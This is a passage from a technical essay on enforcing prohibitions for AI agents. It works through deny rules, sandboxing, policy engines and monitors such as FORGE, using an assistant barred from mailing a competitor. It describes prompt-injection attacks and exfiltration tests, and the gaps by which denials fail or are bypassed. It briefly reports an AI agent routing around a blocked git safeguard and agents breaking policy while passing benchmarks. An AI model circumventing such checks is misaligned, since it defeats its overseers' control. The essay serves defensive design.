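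The exact rule is easy to get wrong. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, a guide for its staff and students, summarises it as "allowRead beats denyRead". Anthropic now states a most-specific-match rule, in which the narrower path applies where read rules overlap. Both descriptions give the same result for the home directory and the project, but they differ if the user then adds a `denyRead` entry for a `secrets` folder inside the project. Shell commands could read the folder under the university's wording, because the project is on the `allowRead` list, but not under Anthropic's, because `secrets` is the narrower path.

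With either rule, someone else's permission can weaken a denial. Claude Code merges the lists from different settings files, so a developer can add a narrow `allowRead` entry inside a region that the organisation blocked. Administrators can prevent this with a setting that ignores all `allowRead` entries except their own.

The same sandbox uses deny-overrides for network addresses, so an entry in `deniedDomains` blocks a domain even if a broader entry in `allowedDomains` covers it. It also uses deny-overrides for passwords and access tokens, where any settings file can add a denial but none can remove a denial that another file added. The sandbox probably treats files differently because users often need to block a large directory, such as the home directory, and reopen one folder inside it. If they had to list every other folder instead, they would soon miss one.

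Mods, which are plugins that run their own code inside Claude Code, can also override a denial. According to Anthropic, a mod can approve a call that a deny rule refuses unless the machine has managed settings or the user has signed in with a Team or Enterprise account. In those cases the denial stands by default, though the organisation can change this.

A user's denial can also disappear when an administrator tightens control. Anthropic documents a managed setting that stops users and projects from defining their own permission rules, including deny rules. An employee who had added an entry about Dana would lose it when the company turned the setting on, unless the company's own list also named her. The equivalent setting for MCP servers, which connect Claude Code to outside tools such as mail, ignores users' lists of permitted servers but keeps their lists of denied ones. That seems the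 better design, since a user's extra denial can't give the agent access that the company wants to withhold.

### Exceptions have to go into the denial

The guarantee that no later permission can restore a denied action has a cost. Suppose the user wants Dana to receive meeting invitations and nothing else. Under deny-overrides, adding "Allow meeting invitations to Dana" has no effect, as the table showed. The user has to change the denial so that it no longer matches invitations. In Cedar, a policy can hold its own exception in an `unless` clause:

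```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"send_email", resource)
when { context.to == "dana@rival.example" }
unless { context.kind == "invitation" };
```

The harness passes facts about the call to Cedar in `context`. The policy denies messages to Dana's address unless the harness has labelled them as invitations. A separate `permit` policy still has to allow the invitation, because an exception to a denial does not grant permission.

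Claude Code offers something similar for file paths. A deny rule whose pattern begins with an exclamation mark removes files from the denials before it:

```
Read(*.env)
Read(!sample.env)
```

Together these rules block every file whose name ends in `.env` except those called `sample.env`. Order matters here, because an exception changes only the rules that come before it. Anthropic also limits each exception to denials from the same source, so an exception in the project's settings can't weaken a denial in the organisation's. An exception also can't unblock a file inside a directory that another rule blocks as a whole. For shell commands, developers who need more complicated exceptions can allow all commands and write a hook that rejects particular ones.

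If an exception has to be written inside the denial, only someone who can edit the denial can create one. If the company's lawyers have banned mail to Dana, a salesperson can't get around the ban by adding an exception. This is less convenient when the lawyers agree to let the sales team send her one contract, because they must edit the denial themselves or ask an administrator to do it. If the exception is awkward to write, the administrator may be tempted to delete the whole denial, which would let everything else through to Dana too.

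### Ranking rules explicitly

Some systems let authors state which rule takes precedence over which, an approach Joshi and colleagues favour. Their prototype, AgenticRei, uses deontic logic, the branch of logic concerned with what is permitted, forbidden and obligatory. Its policies can contain permissions, prohibitions, obligations, such as a duty to report a payment, and dispensations, which waive obligations. They can also contain meta-policies, which are rules about other rules, including some that give a particular permission priority over a particular prohibition.

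In one of the paper's examples, an organisation forbids agents to export any regulated dataset. A separate permission allows the export if the agent presents a credential from a compliance authority named in the policy. A meta-policy ranks this permission above the prohibition, so an agent can export the data only if it has a credential from that authority.

For the mail assistant, a company could keep its prohibition on mail to Dana and add a permission for messages that the legal department has approved:

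permission for mail approved by legal > prohibition on mail to Dana

The prohibition stays unchanged. The ranking applies only to these two rules, so a colleague's permission to write to all contacts still doesn't allow mail to Dana.

A Cedar policy could forbid the export of regulated data `unless` the credential's issuer is the compliance authority, and it would make the same decisions as AgenticRei. Joshi and colleagues therefore overstate the difference when they claim that a conventional engine, which only allows or denies, can't express the export policy. But AgenticRei stores the priority as a separate, named object, so an auditor can see which permission was meant to override which prohibition, and the organisation can control who may change that ranking. Joshi and colleagues also apply this to payments. If the policy sets the amount above which an agent needs treasury approval, raising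 that amount leaves a record. Otherwise, staff might loosen the setting little by little without anyone having decided to.

Ranking rules by priority removes the deny-overrides guarantee that a denial always wins. Anyone who can write both a permission and a priority can restore an action that someone else denied, so the right to set priorities is as sensitive as the right to delete denials. Priorities can also contradict one another, for example when rule A outranks B, B outranks C and C outranks A. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that their policy language still lacks tools for finding conflicts before a policy goes into use. They also haven't solved how to let a subordinate authority extend a parent's rules without being able to override them, which they list as an open problem. Deny-overrides already solves part of this problem, because a subordinate can add denials but cannot cancel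 the parent's.

So far, the evidence for meta-policies consists of worked examples and a prototype. The prototype responds in under 10 milliseconds on a single machine, which is fast enough to check each tool call, but it only simulates verifying credentials. The paper does not test whether people make fewer mistakes when they write priorities than when they write exceptions into denials.

### When the harness can't evaluate a denial

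Deny-overrides assumes that every rule either matches an action or doesn't, but the harness can't determine which when it lacks a fact that the rule refers to. The Cedar policy about invitations shows what can go wrong in that case.

Suppose the assistant sends Dana the minutes, and the harness passes Cedar the address but no `kind`. The address matches, but trying to read the missing `context.kind` raises an error. Cedar skips any policy that raises an error, including a `forbid` policy. The policy that permits mail to all contacts still matches, so Cedar allows the message. By adding an exception for invitations, the user has unintentionally let through every message that has no `kind`.

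The remedy is to check that the fact exists before using it:

```
unless { context has kind && context.kind == "invitation" };
```

If the label is missing, the exception now fails and the prohibition applies. Cedar also has a validator that checks policies against a description of the data they will receive. If that description marks `kind` as optional, the validator rejects the unsafe version before anyone uses it. When Cedar skips a policy, it returns the error along with its decision, so a harness can refuse any call that produces one.

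XACML handles errors differently. A policy can return Permit, Deny, NotApplicable or, if evaluation goes wrong, Indeterminate. Under deny-overrides in version 3.0, if a denial raises an error and a permission matches, the combined result is Indeterminate rather than Permit. What happens next depends on the enforcement point. The standard describes a deny-biased one, which refuses everything except a clear Permit and so stops the message to Dana, and a permit-biased one, which allows everything except a clear Deny and so lets the message through.

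But a missing fact causes an error in XACML only if the policy marks that fact as required. If the recipient's address is optional and the harness doesn't supply it, a denial that looks for Dana's address doesn't match, and a permission for all outgoing mail takes effect. AWS has a similar weakness. A denial that applies when some value equals "rival.example" does not apply to a request without that value. A denial that applies when the value does not equal "company.example" does apply, because AWS counts a missing value as unequal. Two denials that look like different wordings of the same rule can therefore have opposite effects when a fact is missing.

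When software can't evaluate a denial, refusing the request may not always be right. If a service with thousands of policies did this, one faulty denial could block every request, including urgent ones. A mail assistant can ask the user instead, and a message sent an hour late usually does less harm than one sent to a competitor. Claude Code also asks the user about some shell commands when it can't fully work out what they do, instead of treating them as harmless.

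AgenticRei denies the action whenever the engine fails, for example with an exception or a timeout. This doesn't protect against an engine that works but has incomplete facts. If nobody has labelled a dataset as regulated, the prohibition on exporting regulated data doesn't match it, and a general permission to export data would allow the export without any error.

### Denials that do nothing

A denial can also fail because the harness never puts it into effect. Suppose the user runs a mail tool in Claude Code through an MCP server and adds this entry to the deny list in a settings file:

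```
mcp__mail__send_email(to:dana@rival.example)
```

According to Anthropic, Claude Code skips any MCP tool rule that contains parentheses if the rule comes from a settings file, so it skips this one, even though it looks like what the user wants. To block particular values, the user has to pass the rule on the command line when starting Claude Code. Claude Code lists the skipped rule in a warning when an interactive session starts, but someone who dismisses the warning or runs the agent unattended may still believe that the rule about Dana is in force.

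A rule about a tool's input also never matches a call that omits that input. For example, a rule meant to block every choice of model for a helper agent has no effect on a call that doesn't specify a model.

Claude Code handles some faulty entries more safely. If a file path in a deny rule isn't a valid pattern, Claude Code still protects the file with exactly that path, while an allow rule with the same fault approves nothing. In the sandbox's list of blocked network addresses, an ambiguous entry blocks every address it could mean. But Anthropic says that an entry the program can't interpret at all blocks nothing. A stricter design would refuse every call the faulty rule might have covered until somebody fixed the rule.

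Whole sets of denials can fail to apply in the same way. If the sandbox can't start because the computer lacks a required program, Claude Code by default runs shell commands without it, and none of the sandbox's restrictions apply. Claude Code also starts by default without waiting for settings that an organisation delivers from a server, so any denials in those settings may be missing at startup. Settings that make Claude Code exit instead can prevent both failures, but they are off by default.

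### Who brings the denial to the check

Blaze, Feigenbaum and colleagues concluded that explicit denials would never be reliable in some systems. Their KeyNote system decides whether to trust a request that arrives with signed credentials, possibly from several issuers. The requester usually supplies these credentials and could leave out an unfavourable one. KeyNote, specified in *The KeyNote Trust-Management System Version 2* (1999, RFC 2704), therefore has no negative credentials. It is monotonic, which means that presenting an additional credential can never reduce what a requester may do.

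KeyNote still allows exceptions, but the issuer has to write them into the permission. For example, an issuer can write a credential that covers everyone at rival.example on the condition that the address is not Dana's. A requester who leaves out that credential gains nothing, because they lose the permission too. Under deny-overrides, a denial is a separate rule, and the decision is only correct if the enforcement point has that rule.

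This is no problem for the mail assistant as long as the user's own harness stores the denylist and the model can't edit it. It becomes a problem when the assistant passes the job to an agent at another company. If the assistant sends a permission to write to everyone at the meeting and a separate note that rules out Dana, the other agent may lose or ignore the note. It is safer to send a permission that lists only the people who should receive the minutes.

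## What does a denylist entry catch, and what does it miss?

The entry for Dana matches only dana@rival.example, so it misses other addresses that may reach her besides her private account, such as a shared address (sales@rival.example), a mailing list, or the address of an assistant who opens her mail. The entry can also go out of date. If Dana leaves and her old company gives her address to her successor, the harness will block the successor, whom the user never ruled out, but not Dana at her new work address.

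### Different spellings of one name

Part of this gap is only a matter of spelling. Canonicalisation means reducing different spellings of a name to one standard form before comparing them. If c is the function that does this, the harness blocks an address x when

c(x) = c("dana@rival.example").

Nylas (2026), a company that provides mail accounts for AI agents, lets its customers block outgoing messages by recipient. It does only light canonicalisation, converting list entries to lower case, trimming the spaces around them and ignoring case when it compares them with recipients. An entry for Dana therefore also covers `Dana@Rival.Example`. A list of domains rejects full addresses, which would never match.

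Merging some spellings requires guesswork. Many mail providers deliver dana+minutes@rival.example to the same mailbox as dana@rival.example, but others treat them as two mailboxes, and nothing in the address shows which. If c always removes the part after the plus sign, it will sometimes merge two different people. In a denylist, that mistake blocks a message that should have gone out, and the user will probably find out. In an allowlist, it lets mail go to a mailbox nobody approved. A denylist can therefore merge spellings that may mean the same thing, while an allowlist should merge only those that are certain to.

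To connect Dana's work address with her private one, the harness needs a source that links them, such as a contact card that lists both, because respelling one address can't produce the other. A Nylas user could put all of Dana's known addresses in one list and refer to it from several rules, which would all pick up a new entry immediately. If the user's own company runs a mailing list, the harness could also look up its members before sending. It can't do that for a list at rival.example, and it can't detect that a colleague's mailbox forwards everything to Dana.

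The user could block the whole of rival.example instead. This would cover Dana's colleagues and the company's shared addresses, but not her private account. But domains have variants too. According to Anthropic's documentation, a Claude Code rule for web requests to `rival.example` ignores capitalization and a trailing dot but matches only that exact host, so it doesn't cover `docs.rival.example`. A rule for `*.rival.example` covers subdomains at any depth but not `rival.example` itself, so the user needs both rules.

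Exact matching makes sense for a permission, because some hosting companies give each customer a subdomain, and permission for the company's own site shouldn't extend to its customers' sites. It is more likely to leave a gap in a denial, because an entry for rival.example misses its subdomains. Nylas's `contains` operator would catch every subdomain, but it would also catch archrival.example, which may belong to an unrelated firm.

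### Two names for one file

File paths are easier to canonicalise than addresses, because the operating system can usually report where a path leads. The main complication is the symbolic link, an entry in a folder that points to a file or folder elsewhere. Suppose the user lets Claude Code read `~/project` but denies it `~/legal`, which holds letters about a dispute with Dana's firm. The project folder contains a link called `background` that leads to one of those letters. The letter therefore has two paths, one in a permitted folder and one in a forbidden folder.

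Claude Code checks both names. Let r be the path the model requested and t the file it leads to. For an allow rule covering the paths in A and a deny rule covering the paths in D,

- the allow rule applies if r ∈ A **and** t ∈ A;
- the deny rule applies if r ∈ D **or** t ∈ D.

The letter stays blocked because it is in `~/legal`. A denial applies if either the link's path or the file's real path matches, while a permission applies only if both match. This difference is right because a link is easy to create and doesn't change what is in the file. If one match were enough for a permission, anyone who could add a link to the project folder could extend the permission to any file the link pointed to. If a denial required both paths to match, the same link would bypass the denial.

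As a result, Claude Code also blocks some harmless requests. If a link inside `~/legal` leads to a published statute elsewhere on the disk, Claude Code refuses to read the statute through the link, although it might allow the same file to be read by its own path.

Several of Claude Code's other matching rules also make denials broader than permissions. A denial for `secrets/**` covers any folder named `secrets` at any depth below the current directory, while a permission for `src/**` covers only the `src` folder directly inside that directory. If a shell command starts by setting a variable, Claude Code ignores the setting when it checks deny rules, whatever the variable is. When it checks allow rules, it ignores the setting only for certain variables that Anthropic considers safe.

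The same reasoning applies to a message with several recipients. A denylist should stop the message if any recipient is on it, and an allowlist should let the message through only if every recipient is on it. It's easy to get this wrong with Nylas's `is_not` operator, which is true only when no recipient matches. A user who wants to keep mail inside the company might write:

```
block if recipient.domain is_not "company.example"
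```

By Nylas's definition, this rule blocks a message to Dana alone. But if the assistant addresses the minutes to Dana and three colleagues, the colleagues match `company.example`, so `is_not` is false and the rule doesn't block the message. A rule denying `rival.example` would have blocked it. Nylas's sample code for an allowlist avoids the mistake by checking every address in the `to`, `cc` and `bcc` fields and refusing the whole message if any address is not on the list.

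The result of a correct check can be outdated by the time the agent acts, for example if somebody redirects a link in the meantime. When Claude Code's file tools open an approved file, they confirm that the path still leads to the location that passed the check. If Claude Code can't determine where a path leads, the tools reject it. Email senders can't confirm a message's destination this way, because they can't see where it ends up after the recipient's server accepts it.

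### When the address is not in the call

The call that the harness checked had Dana's address in its `to` field. Another mail tool might have a `reply` operation that takes only a message identifier and some text, and looks up the recipients itself. A rule about `to` can't match a call without that field, so the call passes the check and the tool then fills in Dana's address.

Claude Code's rules for tool inputs have this limit because they check the model's literal input, before the software normalises it. A rule that blocks a model by its short name doesn't match a call that gives the full name. The rules also check only the top level of the input. Nylas's sample code expects recipients as a list of objects, each with an `email` field, so a rule of this kind couldn't match Dana's address inside that list.

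The remedy is to work out the complete list of recipients, check it against the denylist, and then send to exactly those addresses. Nylas recommends a similar approach for replies, in which the developer's code takes the recipients from the original message's sender and reply-to fields and the model supplies only the body. This prevents an instruction hidden in an email from adding a recipient. But if Dana wrote the original message, the code will address the reply to her, so the harness still has to check the denylist.

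### The text of a request and its effect

The text of a call to an ordinary mail tool is a good guide to what will happen, because the tool sends the message to the addresses listed. The text of a shell command is a less reliable guide, because a command is a small program and can be written in many ways that produce the same result. A rule that looks for certain words at the start of a command catches the versions its author thought of but can miss others.

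Anthropic's documentation says that a deny rule for a shell command covers the form the model usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program". A security boundary is a restriction that holds no matter what the program tries to do. Claude Code splits chains of commands into parts and ignores some common wrappers, but its check still depends on how the command is written.

File rules have the same limit. A denial for `~/legal` applies to Claude Code's own file tools and to shell commands that Claude Code recognises as reading files. It does not apply to a script that opens a file there, because the command that starts the script need not mention the file.

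Controlling an effect requires a check at the point where the effect happens, as in Claude Code's sandbox. If a shell command, or any program it starts, tries to open a file in a blocked folder, the operating system blocks access no matter how the command was written. Anthropic recommends using permission rules and the sandbox together.

Deny rules for Claude Code's file tools and sandbox rules for shell commands each cover something the other misses. The University of Vermont warns its staff and students that the most common mistake is assuming the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads. The built-in Read tool runs inside Claude Code itself, outside the sandbox, so a user who wants to keep Claude out of `~/legal` needs both kinds of rule. The university also notes that the sandbox does not run on native Windows.

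A sandbox can't enforce the rule about Dana by itself, because the same mail server may carry messages to Dana, Lee and the user's colleagues, and a list of permitted hosts doesn't distinguish between recipients. But it can block shell commands from connecting to any mail server. Mail then has to go through the mail tool, where the harness checks recipients, unless a host that remains open forwards messages.

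Rules that match command text are still useful because they stop the usual form of an unwanted command, and most of the pressures that lead agents to overstep involve no attacker. They work less well against an overeager agent, which may look for another way when a command fails, as Claude Mythos 5 did when a safeguard blocked its `git` commands.

### Every route by which mail can leave

The rule about Dana holds only if every route for sending mail goes through the denylist check. Security engineers call this requirement complete mediation.

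Saltzer and Schroeder explain why this is hard to establish in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Preventing all unauthorised use is a negative requirement, and proving that a system meets it means showing that the designers anticipated every possible threat. Their example is whether someone called O'Hara can get at a certain file in any way. One has to check whether he has access, whether he can change who has access, whether he can change who may make that change, and so on. In the mail example, one has to check both whether the denylist contains Dana and whether the assistant can edit the denylist.

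Nylas's documentation describes two places to put a check. One is a wrapper, a function in the developer's own code that every call to the send tool passes through. The other is a rule on Nylas's platform, which Nylas evaluates before passing the message to the mail provider. The table compares the two for a denial that names Dana, assuming the assistant's account is on that platform.

| How the material leaves | Wrapper around `send_email` | Rule on the mail platform |
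|---|---|---|
| The assistant calls `send_email` | Checked | Checked |
| A calendar tool sends an invitation through the same account | Missed | Checked |
| Somebody uses the account from an ordinary mail program | Missed | Should be checked |
| The assistant sends from an account with another provider | Missed | Missed |
| The assistant shares a document with Dana by link | Missed | Missed |

The "should be" in the third row marks an inference. Nylas says that messages sent from an ordinary mail program and through its API take the same outbound path, so a rule on that path ought to apply to both. It would then also apply to a person who shares the account, even if the user meant to restrict only the assistant. Giving the assistant its own account, which Nylas recommends for other reasons, avoids this.

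The platform rule also checks more of the message, including addresses in the To, CC and BCC fields and the envelope recipients (the addresses mail servers use for delivery, which need not appear in the visible message). If a rule matches, Nylas rejects the message and stores no sent copy. Nylas also rejects the message if it can't evaluate a blocking rule (for example, because it can't reach the list), and returns an error that means the developer's code should try again later.

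That protection has a gap, because rules that refer to a list stop matching its entries if somebody deletes the list. Nylas's documentation is also inconsistent about which accounts an outbound rule covers. According to the announcement and one guide, outbound rules apply across a customer's whole application, but according to the reference page, a rule does nothing until the customer attaches it to a workspace, which is a group of accounts. An administrator who creates a rule about Dana can check whether it takes effect by blocking an address of their own and sending it a test message.

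A wrapper can do things that the platform can't. It can apply different limits to different jobs because it has access to the rest of the developer's program. It can cap messages per hour (Nylas suggests 50), while the platform offers only a daily cap. It can also do a dry run, in which the assistant writes the message and chooses the recipients but nothing is sent. Nylas therefore advises developers to use both. A plain denial like the one about Dana is better placed on the platform, where it still applies if a programmer adds a new tool and forgets the wrapper.

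Even a single mail service can have several routes with separate lists. AgentMail, another provider of mail accounts for agents, keeps one set of lists for new incoming messages and another for replies to the agent's messages. It checks a reply only against the reply lists, which allow every reply by default. If the user blocks Dana only on the list for new messages, her replies to the agent will still arrive.

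A check that covers only some routes of attack may achieve little. In *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and Lee (2025) tested their own reconstruction of IsolateGPT, an earlier design that asks the user for approval when a tool call crosses from one application to another without being part of the plan. On a version of AgentDojo, a set of tasks such as handling mail and making payments, attacks succeeded on 72% of tasks with IsolateGPT and 81% with no defence. IsolateGPT did not stop injected instructions that stayed within one application, or false information that ended up in a call the agent was meant to make.

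### The case for listing who is allowed

A denylist can miss aliases, subdomains and forgotten routes because it lets through anything its writer didn't think to list. An allowlist blocks anything that isn't listed, so it would refuse Dana's private address even if nobody knew the address existed.

Saltzer and Schroeder advise designers to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion", a principle they call "fail-safe defaults" and credit to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965. They consider exclusion the wrong psychological starting point for a secure design.

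They also observe, in arguing for simple designs, that people don't notice an unwanted way in during normal use because they seldom try it. This gives allowlists another advantage. If the user forgets to put a colleague on an allowlist, the colleague doesn't get the minutes and asks where they are, so the mistake tends to get corrected within days. If the user forgets to put Dana's private address on a denylist, the message goes out, the harness reports success, and the mistake can last for years.

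An allowlist is more practical the fewer people the assistant writes to. Nylas says that most internal agents have reason to email fewer than 20 addresses, and elsewhere that most agents in production need only one or two domains. It gives no data for either figure, but both are plausible for an agent with a single job, such as sending reports to one team. They don't fit a general assistant that answers whoever writes to its user.

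Allowlists have gaps too. An entry for a customer's whole domain lets the agent send the minutes to the wrong person there, and an entry for an internal mailing list lets the minutes reach Dana if someone has added her to it. To catch the first kind of mistake, Nylas suggests logging at least 14 days of dry runs and checking the recipients before letting the agent send anything.

Kim and colleagues' proposed system, Prompt Flow Integrity, applies the same default to incoming data. It splits the agent into two parts. The first has the user's permissions but reads only trusted data, while the second reads everything else and has few or no permissions. When untrusted text arrives, the first part receives a placeholder such as `#DATA0` instead of the text. If it uses the placeholder in a sensitive call, such as sending mail, the system shows the user where the data came from and asks whether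 to go ahead.

The system treats every source as untrusted unless a list says otherwise. In the tests, the trusted sources were the user's own address, the company's addresses, other addresses that stood in for the user's choices, and some websites, including everything under .gov and .edu. These lists determine whose data may steer the agent, but not whom the agent may write to. If Dana is not on the list, text in her meeting invitation can't give the assistant instructions unless the user approves it, but the assistant can still send her the minutes. Enforcing the rule about Dana also requires a list of recipients.

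With these lists in place, no attack in the tests got through without an alert. Kim and colleagues count an attack as stopped whenever the system warns the user, who can then refuse, so the result depends on people reading the warnings. On AgentDojo, the system gave about 1.5 warnings per task, compared with 4.1 for an agent that asked about every tool call. The defended agent completed 62% of the tasks. The undefended agent completed 81%, but in many of those the attack also succeeded. Most of the failures Kim and colleagues examined came from models mishandling the placeholders, so better models may narrow this gap. All the models tested date from 2024.

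The lists are the weaker part of the evidence because the researchers chose the entries to give their benchmark a mix of trusted and untrusted data, and no real user had to write or maintain them. A rule that trusts all of .edu also trusts the student-written pages that universities often host, which shows how coarse an allowlist can become when its author tries to keep it short.

### What a denial still adds

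A sales assistant has to write to new prospects, who are not on any list. Nylas accepts that a fixed allowlist would block much of this work, and suggests replacing it with sending limits and human approval.

One of Nylas's guides goes further and tells developers of such tools to drop the outbound blocking rule too, because it would reject valid messages. That is good advice for a rule that blocks everyone outside a list, but the reason doesn't apply to a rule that blocks one competitor. The entry for Dana doesn't block messages to any other prospect, so a sales assistant can keep it with almost no downside. The entry also matters more for a sales assistant than for one limited to internal mail, because the sales assistant has no allowlist to stop it from emailing Dana.

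A denial is also useful alongside an allowlist, because it keeps Dana out when somebody adds a broad entry such as the one for trade-fair visitors. Prompt Flow Integrity lets users add denials when it warns them about a source. They can choose to trust the source once, always or never, and the system stores "never" as negative trust. If the user later trusts the whole domain, the source would remain untrusted only if "never" took precedence.

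Human approval can cover some of what a denylist misses. Nylas suggests asking a person before an agent first writes to a new domain. If the assistant proposes to send the minutes to an unfamiliar private address, the user may recognise the name beside it as Dana's, which the harness can't do by comparing strings. This works only if the questions are rare enough to get proper attention. Kim and colleagues warn that people may approve alerts blindly for convenience. A denylist reduces the number of questions by handling cases the user has already decided, so the assistant never has to ask about dana@rival.example again.

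## Which prohibitions can a program check at all?

A program can check a prohibition if the rule has a definite answer in every case and the program can observe the facts that determine that answer. The entry for Dana's address meets both conditions, but other rules the user could state just as briefly do not. The table lists six versions of the rule, from easiest to hardest to check.

| Rule | What a checker has to observe | Can code decide it? |
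|---|---|---|
| Never send to dana@rival.example | The recipients | Yes |
| Never send to anyone at her firm | The recipients and where they work | Yes, if the records are right |
| Never send her more than three messages a day | The recipients, the clock and earlier messages | Yes, with a counter |
| Never send her anything derived from the salary file | Everything that fed into the message | Approximately, by refusing too much |
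| Never let her find out about the merger | Everything she can observe, in this run and in others that could have happened | Not from one run, but code can enforce a stricter rule |
| Never write anything she would find insulting | How she would react | No, because people don't agree on the answers |

### The address and the firm

The rule about Dana's address needs only the list of recipients. A rule about everyone at her firm also depends on where each recipient works, which the mail call doesn't state. The harness has to look it up in a directory or contact list. In Datalog, the logic language that Palumbo and colleagues use for their monitor, the rule might look like this:

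```
Deny(a) :- SendsTo(a, x), WorksAt(x, "Rival").
```

This means "deny action `a` if it sends something to a person `x`, and `x` works at Rival." Datalog treats any fact missing from its records as false, so the rule lets mail through to a consultant whose employer nobody has recorded. The user can add a rule that does the opposite:

```
Deny(a) :- SendsTo(a, x), not EmployerKnown(x).
```

Now the harness also blocks mail to Lee until somebody records where Lee works. A program can check both rules in every case, but the user has to choose whether it should allow or block mail when the records don't show where a recipient works.

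### Three messages a day

To enforce a daily limit, the harness has to keep a record of earlier calls. If the limit is three messages a day to Dana, the harness refuses any further message once it has sent Dana three that day.

The programmer still has to decide what "a day" means. If the count restarts at midnight, the assistant can send three messages at 23:59 and three more at 00:01. A limit on any 24-hour period would block the fourth message. If Dana has already received two messages and the assistant proposes two more at once, a poorly written harness may check both against the limit before counting either, and Dana gets four. To prevent this, the harness has to check and count in a single step.

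*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system that gives the agent a short-lived signed permission, with a budget of calls, for each approved action. In its banking example, a permission to send money covers one payment and expires after 30 seconds. This limits what the agent can do with one permission, but a daily limit on mail to Dana needs a count that carries over from one permission to the next.

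Palumbo and colleagues' monitor can also apply rules to accumulated history. One rule for a programming agent blocks further edits once edits that haven't passed a security scan total more than 1,000 lines. But Datalog has no built-in notion of time, so anyone writing a rate limit has to handle the timestamps in the rules. Palumbo and colleagues suggest adding time operators to the language.

### What a monitor can enforce

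The harness can identify the exact call that would break the rule about the address, the firm or the daily limit. Once that call has taken effect, nothing the assistant does can undo the violation.

Fred Schneider showed why this matters in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). He considered a monitor that watches a single run of a system, meaning the sequence of everything the system does, and can only stop the run. He proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. A policy is a safety property if, for every run σ that violates it,

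some finite beginning of σ is such that every run with that beginning also violates the policy.

A monitor can use only what has happened so far in a run, and stopping the run rules out every possible continuation. It can therefore enforce a policy exactly only if each violation can be detected at a definite point in the run.

"Answer Dana within a day" is a safety property, because the rule is violated at a definite moment, when the day ends. Without the deadline it wouldn't be one, since the assistant could always answer later. But a monitor that can only stop the assistant can't enforce the deadline either, because stopping the assistant doesn't produce an answer. Being a safety property is therefore necessary but not sufficient for such a monitor to enforce a rule. Prohibitions suit monitors better than duties do, since an assistant can usually comply with a prohibition by doing nothing.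 A harness that blocks one call and lets the model continue is more flexible than Schneider's monitor, but the difference hardly matters for a rule like the one-day deadline.

### Predicting a program is harder than checking a call

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, is about what programs do, not how their code is written. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it behaves that way. People sometimes cite the theorem as proof that software can't check what an agent does.

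Suppose the assistant writes this script and asks the harness to run it:

```
run_long_search()
send_email("dana@rival.example", "The search has finished.")
```

A script might run a search and mail Dana only if the search ends. A checker that could always determine in advance whether such a script would mail Dana could also determine whether any search would end. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine whether a program will end for all programs.

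But the harness can enforce the rule about Dana's address without predicting what the script will do. It can let the script run and check any mail call it makes. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to that check, which only compares a finished request with one denylist entry. This is another reason to check where the effect happens, as a sandbox does, instead of examining the text of a command.

The theorem still allows some checking in advance. A checker can approve the scripts it can prove harmless and refuse the rest, which will include some harmless ones. Policy languages can also avoid the problem by leaving out features that allow endless computation, as Datalog does.

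The theorem doesn't explain why the model itself is unpredictable either. A model with a fixed limit on its input and output has a finite number of possible inputs, so someone could test them all in principle, but in practice there are far too many.

### Anything derived from the salary file

Suppose the assistant reads the salary file while helping the user plan a budget. Later it drafts a message to Dana that includes the line, "Even our most senior people earn less than you're asking." No text from the file appears in the message, so a search for matching text finds nothing. The harness can catch the problem only if it has a record that information from the file went into the message.

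Information-flow tracking records where data came from. The harness attaches a label, often called a taint, to data from a chosen source and copies the label to whatever the system produces from that data. Before a call takes effect, the harness checks the labels on the call's contents.

In the first version of their paper, *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems*, Palumbo and colleagues called their monitor PCAS. They later renamed it FORGE. It keeps a dependency graph in which every message, tool call and tool result is a point, and an arrow from one point to another means that the later event depends on the earlier one. When a model writes a response, FORGE draws an arrow to it from every message in the model's input, because nothing outside the model shows which messages it used. The salary example gives this chain:

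salary file → budget summary → message to Dana

Two Datalog rules are enough to follow chains of any length:

```
Depends(later, earlier) :- Edge(earlier, later).
Depends(later, earlier) :- Depends(later, middle), Edge(earlier, middle).
```

The first rule covers a single arrow. The second extends a chain backwards by one arrow, and the program applies it until it finds nothing new. A linear log of the conversation would make these chains harder to trace when several agents pass work to one another, because the order of events doesn't show which events influenced which.

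Palumbo and colleagues' running example of a prohibition is a single line:

```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

FORGE denies an action if it sends something outside, depends on untrusted content and carries a secret. All three conditions have to hold, because the rule targets prompt injections that aim to get private data out. If the assistant had read the salary file but nothing untrusted, this rule would allow the message to Dana. The user's prohibition needs a rule without the condition about untrusted content:

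```
Deny(a) :- SendsTo(a, "dana@rival.example"), Depends(a, f), SalaryFile(f).
```

In one experiment, Palumbo and colleagues had an agent summarise a document containing a planted instruction to send top-secret merger plans to an outside auditor. The document claimed that the company's security chief had approved this. With only a prompt telling it not to leak data, GPT-4.1-mini sent the plans in all five trials. With FORGE enforcing a rule like the three-part one, no plans went out, and the agent still completed a legitimate mailing task every time. Five trials of one attack on a small model are weak evidence of how well prompts work in general, but FORGE's success didn't depend on the model recognising the attack.

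### How much enforcement helped

Palumbo and colleagues also tested FORGE on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. Most of the rules concerned matters such as who may cancel a booking, and the researchers wrote them in Datalog by hand with help from Claude Code. They chose six tasks representing different kinds of violation and ran each one five times with each of three models. Agents that had the policy only in their prompts passed 52 of 90 trials. Agents with FORGE passed 88 of 90, and the researchers attributed the two failures to mistakes in reasoning, not policy violations.

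The gain was much smaller across all 164 tasks, partly because FORGE had nothing to block in most of them. The pass rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the shop tasks. For the combinations of airline task and model where FORGE blocked at least one call, the pass rate rose from 38.6% to 69.7%. For the other airline combinations, it stayed at 84.8%. The six-task result is therefore a good guide to what enforcement can do when agents are likely to break a rule, but not to its average benefit.

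An agent can pass a task while breaking the policy, because the benchmark mostly checks the final state of the database. In 17 of the shop trials without FORGE, the agent looked up products before verifying the customer's identity, which the policy forbids. Thirteen of those trials still received full marks.

### When taint spreads

Since FORGE can't tell which parts of its input a model used, it assumes that the model may have used all of them. This keeps it from missing a connection between the salary file and a message to Dana, but it also creates connections that don't exist. An ordinary day could go like this:

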